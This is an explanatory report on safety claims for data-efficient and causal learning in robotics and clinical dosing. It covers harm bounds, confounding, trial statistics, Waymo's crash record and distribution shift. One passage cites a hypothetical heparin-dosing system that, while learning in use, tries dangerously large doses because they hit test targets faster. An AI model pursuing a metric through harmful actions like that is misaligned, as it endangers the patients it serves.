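# Data-efficient and causal learning for robots and clinical decisions: the safety claims and the evidence

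## The safety claims and the terms they are made in

Data-efficient learning and causal learning are two approaches to building machines that act where mistakes can injure people. A data-efficient learner needs little experience to reach a given level of performance. A causal learner uses a model of what causes what, whereas most machine learning captures only which things tend to occur together. Researchers in robotics and medicine have proposed both approaches, often combined with learning from a person who steps in and corrects the machine. They argue that ordinary machine learning needs large amounts of data and tends to fail when conditions change. They also make claims about safety, but differ a good deal in what they promise and what they assume.

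### A robot arm and a drug dose

A robot arm that passes parts to a worker across a bench may touch the worker. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that careful planning makes contact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people move in ways that no planner foresees. The effect of a contact depends on what came before it. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, notes that the 2025 robot standard distinguishes between an arm pushing a person who can still move away and an arm clamping a hand that cannot. If the arm moves a few centimetres further, it only nudges the person who is free to move, but it injures the clamped hand.

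Training a system to control a robot arm does not by itself rule out collisions. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, tested a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On a simulated benchmark of cluttered scenes, its collision avoidance rate was 23.1%. Adding a separate filter that corrected unsafe commands before they reached the motors raised the rate to 91.2%.

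The AI Clinician is a research system for sepsis (severe infection with organ failure) that suggests how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, a patient should get. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how its developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, cut each stay into four-hour blocks, and sorted every block into one of 750 patient states, each with a suggested dose of fluid and vasopressor. Too little treatment leaves blood pressure low and the organs failing, while too much fluid accumulates in the body and is itself a risk factor for organ failure.

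In both robotics and clinical care, an action changes the next situation. A robot arm's movement affects where the worker's hand is next, and a noon dose affects the blood pressure reading at four. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* describes dosing as a chain of linked choices. Some errors in the chain are permanent. Neither kind of system can learn by unrestricted trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* says randomised exploration is rarely ethical in patient care.

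Roboticists can often train controllers in simulation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a humanoid and a small drone, then ran the controllers on the real machines without further training. For sepsis, however, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, note that no simulator is good enough for researchers to explore the limits of safe dosing without putting patients at risk.

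### What counts as a safety property

From here on, a safety property is a statement that, under named assumptions, harm stays below some bound, either during learning or in use. Anyone who asserts one has to specify the assumptions, the measure of harm, the bound, and which of the two phases it covers.

The contact limits for robot arms are a good specimen, because every part is in plain view. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Treat the arm as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v_0$ towards a body part of mass $m_H$ at rest, and treat the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move together, and the spring has absorbed the energy

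$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v_0^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

A spring of stiffness $k$ under force $F$ stores energy $F^2/2k$. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest force the body part should bear, setting the stored energy at $F_{\max}$ equal to the kinetic energy of the impact, $\mu v^2/2$, gives a speed limit of $v_{\max} = F_{\max}/\sqrt{\mu k}$, where $\mu$ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part. The harm is force on the body, and the bound is $F_{\max}$. The assumptions include a linear spring and no energy lost on impact. They also include pain thresholds measured by pressing slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults, then at least doubled for impacts shorter than half a second. The formula can still be applied to a child or a frail patient, but the thresholds were not measured on such people.

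Few learned systems come with an explicit safety guarantee. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts the guarantees that researchers offer into three levels. At the strongest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every time step. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability. At the weakest level, training only encourages compliance, for instance by penalising violations or by keeping their expected total under a threshold.

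A robot with a 99% chance of being safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe over 100 independent steps. Mestres and colleagues therefore require the robot to stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit expected total cost instead, and require every policy the robot tries while learning, including the first, to meet the limit. The two kinds of limit can rank the same robots differently. Suppose cost is the number of time steps in contact with a person. A robot that brushes someone for one step in 10% of runs and a robot that pins someone for ten steps in 1% of runs both have an expected cost of 0.1. They therefore meet the same limits on expected cost, but the second robot meets stricter limits on the probability of contact.

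Every guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions. Vignola and colleagues state that without structural assumptions about how the system behaves, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their proof assumes a prior model of the robot with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every behaviour within that limit. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theorems. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method works on those two robots, but the bound is unproved for them.

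In the clinic, even the measure of harm is hard to define. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, among them giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Clinicians had made one of the four at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 of these points, and a version retrained with penalties for such choices did so at 18,929. These figures count listed hazards in old records, and no patient received the doses the models recommended. A listed decision may also be appropriate for some patients, such as those with brain injuries, who may need high blood pressure.

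Four safety properties are at issue in the debate over data-efficient and causal learning.

The first safety claim is that the machine makes few harmful errors while it learns. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical system that violates this claim. It controls an infusion of heparin, a blood thinner, and keeps learning while in use. It starts to try dangerously large doses because they bring clotting test results into the target range faster.

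The second property is stable behaviour under changed conditions. A system has this property if there is a bound on how much worse it gets when its environment changes, over a named range of changes. An environment is one setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one year or one room. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in.

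The third claim is that the machine correctly estimates what an action will do. This claim bounds prediction error, so it limits harm only indirectly, through the choices that people or machines base on the prediction.

The last is a person's ability to stop the system. Industry has long required emergency stops, and IBF Solutions reports that the revised ISO 10218 standard now also calls for a normal stop as a safety function. Providing a stop button is easier than designing oversight that people can sustain. Challen and colleagues imagine an insulin pump that works only if the patient enters every detail of every meal, which few people could keep doing.

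### Policies and how machines learn them

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as a motor command or a drug dose. Medical statisticians call much the same thing a dynamic treatment regime, which *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* describes as a sequence of rules that take the patient's history so far and return an action (continue, pause or switch).

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, including the expert's bad habits. It needs no definition of success. Reinforcement learning defines success through a reward, a number assigned to what happens, and searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. The AI Clinician's original reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not.

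Reinforcement learning can be online or offline. An online learner acts, sees the consequences and adjusts, so its early mistakes affect real equipment or people unless it trains in simulation. An offline learner works from a fixed set of past records and cannot try actions itself. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that these records must include rewards, which imitation learning does not need. Offline learning removes the danger of experimenting, but the learner may settle on actions that rarely appear in the records and have to guess their consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central danger of offline learning.

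Judging such a policy before anyone uses it requires off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well the policy would do from records made under a different one. *ABC's of AI* discusses a 2025 example, OVISS, which studied when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. From the records of more than 14,000 patients, its developers projected that following their model would have cut the odds of death by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.81). This is only a projection because the records show what clinicians chose and what followed, and the patients whom the model would have treated differently were never treated that way.

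### Severity, treatment, survival

An invented example shows why that gap is awkward. A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 patients, 95 survive | 400 patients, 360 survive |
| Severe | 400 patients, 240 survive | 100 patients, 50 survive |
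| All | 500 patients, 335 survive (67%) | 500 patients, 410 survive (82%) |

Treated patients die more often overall, but the drug is associated with higher survival among both the mildly ill (95% with the drug, 90% without) and the severely ill (60% with, 50% without). Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action (giving the drug) and the outcome (survival) and so creates a misleading association between them. A learner given data only on treatment and survival would conclude that the drug increases deaths.

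A structural causal model makes the situation explicit. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes plus independent noise, in the form that Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, set out for clinical readers. With $Z$ for severity, $X$ for treatment, $Y$ for survival and an $N$ for each noise term:

$$Z := N_Z, \qquad X := f_X(Z, N_X), \qquad Y := f_Y(X, Z, N_Y).$$

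To intervene on treatment is to strike out the middle equation and set $X$ from outside. The notation for this is do$(X = x)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, stress the difference from merely observing $X = x$: observing picks out the patients who happened to be treated, who are mostly severe, while do$(X = x)$ concerns the whole population with everybody treated. In symbols, the records follow $P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z)$. The intervention deletes the factor $P(x \mid z)$, the doctors' habit of treating the severe cases, and leaves the other two alone. Survival if everybody gets the drug is then

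$$P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{do}(X{=}1)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1, z) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 77.5\%,$$

against 70% if nobody does. The drug helps by 7.5 percentage points, where the raw comparison had it doing harm by 15.

The correction works because the table records severity and severity is the only confounder. Real hospital records may not meet these conditions. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning the drug at random, so severity does not affect who receives it. Robot logs can be confounded in the same way. If a robot signals its intended path mostly when a corridor is crowded, signalling will look as if it causes failed crossings. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) compares naive and causally adjusted estimates of such a signal's effect on the same data.

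A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in one case, to the same patient, had the action been different. Suppose a severely ill woman got the drug and died. The table doesn't show whether she would have lived without it. In one possible model, $N_Y$ is a single degree of frailty, and a severe patient survives if she is among the sturdiest 60% with the drug or the sturdiest 50% without it. This woman would then have died either way. In another, survival with the drug and survival without it depend on separate, unrelated luck, so she would have had an even chance of living untreated. Both models reproduce every number in the table and give the same answers about do$(X = x)$. Counterfactual claims therefore need assumptions about the equations themselves, because even a perfect trial could not distinguish the two models.

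### Two meanings of "intervention"

From here on, "intervention" means only setting a variable from outside the system, written do$(X = x)$ in the causal literature. Much of robotics uses the same word for a person taking the controls. When a person stops, overrides or corrects a machine, this report uses the term "human takeover", whatever the original paper calls it.

A reader who confuses the two senses of "intervention" could easily mistake a log of takeovers and their outcomes for an experiment. People usually take over because a situation already looks bad, much as the doctors in the example treat the patients who are already worse off, so the log resembles the hospital's records more than a trial.

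### The argument in four premises

The case for causal models and human takeovers, as its supporters make it across both fields, comes down to four premises.

1. Heavy data needs expose people to harm. A learner that needs many trials has many chances to hurt somebody while it is still bad at the task. Vignola and colleagues name the number of interactions required and safety as the two basic barriers to training robots in deployment.

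2. Learned correlations break under shift. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, imagine a sepsis predictor that does well at the hospital that built it and badly at another, because the second hospital's monitors produce different readings for the same patient. A related failure, causal confusion, occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the right action without causing it.

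3. Causal relations are more stable. In another of the examples that Butler and colleagues use, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer leads to weight loss. If a health service widens its screening, doctors catch more tumours early and the typical weight loss at diagnosis changes, while the effect of smoking on the lungs stays as it was. A predictor built on relations of the second sort should survive the new policy.

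4. Human takeovers block harm and supply missing information. A worker who halts the arm prevents that particular injury. If she then guides it along a better path, she also adds a correct action for a situation in which the machine was about to go wrong, and the original training data may have had few such situations.

Supporters conclude from these premises that a machine that learns from little data, relies on causal relations and lets a person take over will be safer than one trained in the usual way. The first two premises would equally support keeping learned systems away from patients and workers altogether, so the case for building the machines depends on the third and fourth.

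## Why a need for large amounts of data is a hazard

The premise that a need for large amounts of data exposes people to harm mixes up three quantities: the experience a learner needs to perform well, the harmful errors it makes while learning, and the evidence an outsider needs to believe the finished system is safe. A method can reduce one without reducing the others.

### Trials and injuries

Suppose a learner makes $N$ attempts near people, and attempt $t$ causes harm with probability $h_t$. The expected number of harmful events during learning is

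$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t .$$

A need for more data raises the number of attempts, $N$, but the harm from each attempt, $h_t$, depends on where it takes place and how poorly the learner still performs. A simulated robot can fall a million times without hurting anyone, and the AI Clinician learned from old records without changing any patient's dose. But a robot that learns to lift people out of bed in only forty attempts may still drop someone in one of the first few.

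Some methods therefore try to lower $h_t$ directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes robots that remember the states from which they have already completed a task, and explore further only while they can probably get back to those states. Other designs in the same thesis estimate the chance of an unsafe event and switch to a recovery manoeuvre when it gets too high. A robot that avoids risky states also learns less about the task, so lowering $h_t$ can raise $N$. The learner that needs the fewest attempts is therefore not necessarily the safest to train.

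Most failures during practice injure no one, but they can still take up time and labour. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured how a real robot spent its time while practising with cubes. Under one rule for when to try again, 79% of attempts succeeded, but failures still took up 27% of the execution time. Under another rule, most of the human labour went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach. Mistakes with cubes rarely do lasting harm, but other mistakes can. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a damaged object, and the same is true of an injured patient.

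A need for large amounts of data is therefore a hazard when the data come from an unskilled learner's attempts on real equipment or real people, but this is not true of data in general.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Showing that a system is safe takes a separate body of data. Suppose the system causes harm with unknown probability $p$ per trial, and has come through $n$ independent trials without harm. A clean run of this length has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

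$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the system learned, so a robot that mastered its task from ten demonstrations needs the same 30,000 trials as one trained on ten million.

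A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing the test by chance, with at least one failure in 30,000 trials. Looser targets require far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence, but few people would accept working beside a robot arm that could hit them in one episode out of twenty.

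Drug safety specialists use the same arithmetic. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if a side effect never appears among $n$ patients, the upper limit on its risk is $3/n$, and the rule also applies to subgroups. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases limits the risk to 1 in 1,000. If only 60 of those patients had kidney disease, the limit for people with kidney disease is 1 in 20. Most learned dosing systems are far from having trial data on this many patients, since few have been through a prospective trial at all.

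The bound also holds only if the trials are independent, and robot trials often share a bench, an operator or a long session. Suppose an arm fails only in a certain kind of glare, and the light stays the same all day. Then 30,000 clean trials spread over 100 days provide only 100 independent samples of the lighting. The upper bound is then 3% of days having that glare, and the arm might fail every time on those days.

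Using a nuclear power station's protection system as an example, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming tests are statistically independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that the effect ranges from almost none to too large to ignore, and that a record with no failures sometimes gives less confidence than a record with some. One possible reason is that a long run without failures may mean the tests kept repeating an easy situation, while scattered failures show that the tests varied.

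Changed conditions weaken the bound more. *CUBICS* (2026) discusses methods that replace a single overall failure rate with a separate rate for each kind of situation. The overall rate is then $\sum_c w_c\,p_c$, where $w_c$ is the share of use in condition $c$ and $p_c$ is the failure rate there. Suppose a warehouse robot has completed 30,000 trials without a failure, 30 of them on a wet floor. The bound for wet floors alone is about 10%. If the same robot moves to a site where the floor is wet a tenth of the time, the bound on its overall failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the original figure.

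If the robot changes, the new version strictly speaking has no trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to carry over part of the old record, using assessors' partial knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a later method that assumes the new version is an improvement. That is a large assumption, and it is often in doubt. Relying on it is especially problematic for machines that keep learning from human corrections, because a policy that changes every week never accumulates 30,000 trials of its own.

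### The Waymo record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars are the best real example because they have driven enough miles to give meaningful statistics. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND, a US research organisation, that a developer would need 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the $3/n$ bound with miles in place of trials.

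Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. The 82% reduction the company advertises is based on plenty of events, about 180 injury crashes compared with the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Deaths are so much rarer that nearly the same mileage would only just satisfy RAND's test, and only if there were no deaths and the car stayed the same throughout.

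The comparison involves some judgement, because Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The reduction also varies by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, and by type of crash, from 96% for crashes with other vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks Waymo's system changes constantly and may now differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

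On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo told Sataua that there were no injuries or collisions. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

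Waymo's cars had already entered closed highway sections at least 13 times, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars then entered another closure. Earlier recalls had dealt with flooded roads and stopped school buses, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

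The ban and the 82% are compatible because they cover different things. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and neither side of the comparison includes appreciable snow. Driving into a closure without hurting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, even though someone could easily have been hurt. A system with an enormous amount of driving experience can therefore be measurably safer than people on ordinary streets and still repeat the same dangerous mistake in a rare situation. The case counts equally against the idea that needing a lot of data makes a system unsafe overall and the hope that enough miles will cover every situation. Nobody has tested whether a causal or data-efficient learner would have stayed out of the closure.

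### Relearning only what changed

Supporters of causal models argue that a model with causal structure should need less data to adapt after a change. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, assume that a change in the world usually alters only one or a few mechanisms, where a mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes. If so, a model with a separate part for each mechanism would need to relearn only the affected parts.

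Take an illness $A$ that causes a test result $B$, each with $N$ possible values. One model stores $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, following the causal direction. Another stores $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$. With enough training data the two predict equally well, because each can represent any joint distribution of $A$ and $B$. Then winter comes and some illnesses become more common, while the test works as before. The causal model has to relearn $P(A)$, which has $N-1$ free parameters, since the probabilities must add up to one. In the reversed model, Bayes' rule,

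$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)},$$

carries the change into both parts, so it has to relearn

$$(N-1) + N(N-1) = N^2 - 1$$

parameters. For $N = 10$ that is 99 against 9. If the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the causal model should need about an eleventh of the data.

To check this, Bengio and colleagues generated 100 artificial training distributions with $N = 10$ and changed the distribution of the cause in 100 ways for each. The causal model adapted faster, with the largest advantage in the first 10 to 20 examples, but both models eventually reached the same accuracy. In a clinic, a causal model would make bad predictions for a shorter time after such a change.

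Counting parameters turns out to be a poor explanation, however. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, note that standard bounds for this kind of learning, in which the model adjusts its parameters a little after each example, typically do not depend on how many parameters need adjusting. They depend on how far the parameters have to travel. After $T$ examples, the expected error is at most

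$$\frac{\delta/a + aB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \delta = \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^{*} \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the nearest set of parameters that fits the new situation, $a$ sets the step size and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. When the cause changes, Le Priol and colleagues prove that $\delta$ is at least $N$ times larger for the reversed model. The original claim survives here, on better grounds.

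A change to the effect is another matter. Suppose the laboratory's machine breaks and returns results unrelated to the illness. The causal model now has to move its prediction for every illness separately to the same new distribution. For such changes the difference in distance is

$$\delta_{\text{causal}} - \delta_{\text{reversed}} = (N-1)\left(\lVert s^{*} - c \rVert^2 - R^2\right),$$

where $s^*$ describes the new distribution of results on a logarithmic scale, and the centre $c$ and radius $R$ depend on the original one. The causal model has the shorter way to go only if $s^*$ falls within distance $R$ of $c$. Outside this region the model with the arrow pointing the wrong way has the advantage. Simulations with 100 random distributions in each setting gave a mixed picture:

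| Type of data | Faster after a change to the cause | Faster after a change to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 categories, probability spread widely | Causal model, clearly | Reversed model |
| 20 categories, probability concentrated on a few | Causal model, slightly | Neither |
| Normally distributed variables | Causal model, slightly | Neither |

In the widely spread case, the causal model still performed better on average over an equal mix of both changes. It is therefore a reasonable choice when one does not know what will change, but it is not guaranteed to perform better.

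These experiments gave the learner the relevant variables, but a robot would first have to find them in camera images. Bengio and colleagues also explored this problem on synthetic data, by training an encoder to recover causal variables from low-level observations. Cornille, Laenen and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Factor Disentanglement for Few-Shot Domain Adaptation in Video Prediction*, studied it in artificial video of moving objects and of the game Pong, making 17 variants with one altered mechanism each. They trained models to keep separate mechanisms in separate parameters, using labels that showed when something had acted on each factor. The gains depended on the dataset and the underlying network, and appeared only where training had separated the factors. None of the three studies used data from a robot or a hospital, so the saving has been shown only in artificial settings.

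### Spending the data in advance

Roboticists who favour scale answer the first premise differently. They accept that robots need large amounts of data, but supply it elsewhere, before the robot encounters people it might hurt. Luo and colleagues describe general-purpose policies trained on large collections of recordings from many tasks and sometimes many robot bodies. Developers fine-tune such a policy for a new job, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new data. They rarely retrain it from scratch.

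A policy pretrained on a million recorded episodes might then need fifty demonstrations to learn to unload a particular dishwasher. Its total training takes an enormous amount of data, but it is highly data-efficient in the kitchen, where people are present. Much of the supposed conflict between large-scale learning and data efficiency depends on whether one counts all the training data or only the data collected on site. Corrections from people during practice can shorten the on-site training further. I find no good objection in principle to pretraining as an answer to the worry about harmful trial and error, provided that the early data came from simulation or carefully supervised demonstrations.

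 The reply is weaker on the other two quantities.

More practice does not reliably remove the remaining errors. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that adding data from a robot's own unsupervised attempts often brings modest gains, which level off and can even reverse. *SafeManip* (2026) checked manipulation policies against a list of safety rules. Each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs on the RoboCasa365 benchmark and in 3% to 27% on LIBERO. Some of these runs completed the task, so a success rate would count them as successes. Each time a situation called for care, a policy was 1.7 to 7 times as likely to break a rule in a failed run as in a successful one. Wilkinson and colleagues also measured poor collision avoidance without a safety filter.

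Showing that fine-tuning has improved a robot often takes more trials than are run. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty trials, a common number for hardware tests, are too few to detect that difference reliably. Fine-tuning also produces a new policy, so the evidence for its safety has to come largely from trials of that policy, however much data went into the previous one.

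### Many rules that fit the same few examples

Small datasets are also dangerous. Suppose a robot decides whether to stop based on ten yes-or-no observations, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible situations. Twenty different examples fix the right answer for 20 of them and leave 1,004 open, so $2^{1004}$ different rules match every example the robot has seen but differ on the other situations.

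Learners usually prefer simple rules, which narrows the choice, but a simple rule can fit the data by accident. For example, a study might include ten patients, some of whom responded to a drug, and record 20,000 yes-or-no laboratory measurements for each patient that are unrelated to the response. If each measurement is as likely to be yes as no, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten patients' responses, so about 20 of the measurements will look like perfect predictors. With 30 patients, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 50,000.

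A data-efficient learner has to make up for missing examples with assumptions, such as those in a causal graph. Kaddour and colleagues explain that a graph reduces the number of parameters by leaving out arrows between variables that do not affect each other directly. For three variables with ten values each, a full table of joint probabilities has 999 free parameters. If the first variable affects the third only through the second, 189 are enough. But if a direct effect does exist, the smaller model cannot represent it, and a small dataset may not contain enough evidence to reveal the mistake. Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions in many cases cannot be tested with the data at hand, and sometimes cannot be tested with any data.

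Collecting more of the same data does not always solve the problem. The two models that Bengio and colleagues compared fitted a large training set equally well and differed only when the distribution changed. If everybody at a factory wears an orange vest, the rules "stop for a person" and "stop for orange" give the same result on every recording made there, however many are collected. The rules give different results when a visitor walks in without a vest.

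## How learned systems fail when conditions change

The visitor without an orange vest is a small example of distribution shift. How badly a system fails and what would repair it depend on which part of its data has changed.

### What can change

Write $X$ for a system's inputs, such as a camera image or a set of blood tests, and $Y$ for the outcome it has to predict. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

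$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Butler and colleagues describe the standard kinds of shift as a change in one factor while its partner stays the same.

If the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same, the system receives unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model trained on younger patients may have to assess older ones. A perfect model of $P(Y \mid X)$ would be unaffected, but a real model trained on data from few 85-year-olds has to extrapolate.

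The frequency of the outcome, $P(Y)$, can change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of positive results are correct. In a clinic where 2% have it, only 16% of the same test's positive results are correct. If doctors at the clinic trust a positive result as much as doctors at the hospital do, they will treat many healthy people.

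When the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, changes, the same input goes with a different outcome. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose official definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same readings could count as septic under one definition and not the other, so a model trained on the old labels became wrong when the definition changed, even though the patients had not.

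According to Butler and colleagues, these pure cases are rarer in healthcare than mixtures of them. The remedy depends on what has changed. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training records that resemble the new patients, can help when only $P(X)$ has changed. It did not help in their example of two hospitals with different monitors, where the right fix was to recalibrate the measurements.

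A system can also cause a shift by its own actions. If $s$ is the current situation and $a$ the action, a policy $\pi$ produces the next situation $s'$ with probability

$$P_\pi(s') = \sum_{s,a} P_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Even if the physics of the room never changes, replacing a human expert's policy with a learned one changes the situations the robot encounters. If the robot's arm reaches a centimetre too far and tips over a cup, its next camera image shows a tipped cup, which may not appear in any of the expert's demonstrations.

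### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much this last kind of shift can worsen the performance of a learner that copies an expert. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action would differ from the expert's at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. Testing on recorded demonstrations measures $\varepsilon$, because the recordings contain only the expert's states.

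Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert reaches. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After a mistake, it may be somewhere no demonstration covers, and the proof allows for the worst: the full cost of 1 at every step from then on. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

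$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \varepsilon T^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If each error affected only its own step, the total would be at most $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$. The learner's score on the recordings is the same in both cases.

The $T^2$ comes from assuming that the learner may never recover from a mistake. There are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can ruin up to $T$ steps. If the learner always got back to familiar states within five steps, the expected number of ruined steps would be roughly $5\varepsilon T$, or 0.5. This is why demonstrations of how to recover can help more than further demonstrations of perfect work. It is also why DAgger, an algorithm discussed alongside human takeovers, collects the expert's advice in states that the learner has reached.

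The bound is a worst case, but it can be reached. A learner with a 10% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards has the same average error of 0.001. If it never recovers, its expected extra cost is 10, compared with about 4.9 if the errors are spread evenly over the run.

### Rearranging the table

LIBERO tests robot learning with simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup into a basket. By 2025, several vision-language-action models were completing more than 90% of its tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks, with the objects moved so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. A model could therefore score very highly by memorising the movements.

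In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one of seven factors at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. They generated 14,000 altered tasks and kept 10,030 after removing those that all or most of their baseline models could solve. The absolute scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of such changes.

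In tests by Fei and colleagues, success fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or the starting pose. Changes to lighting and background reduced success much less for most of the models. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped under changed lighting because its close-up view stayed fairly stable. Rewording the instruction also had little effect, apparently because the instruction had little influence on what the models did. When Fei and colleagues deleted it, one model did about as well as before on a suite of object-moving tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

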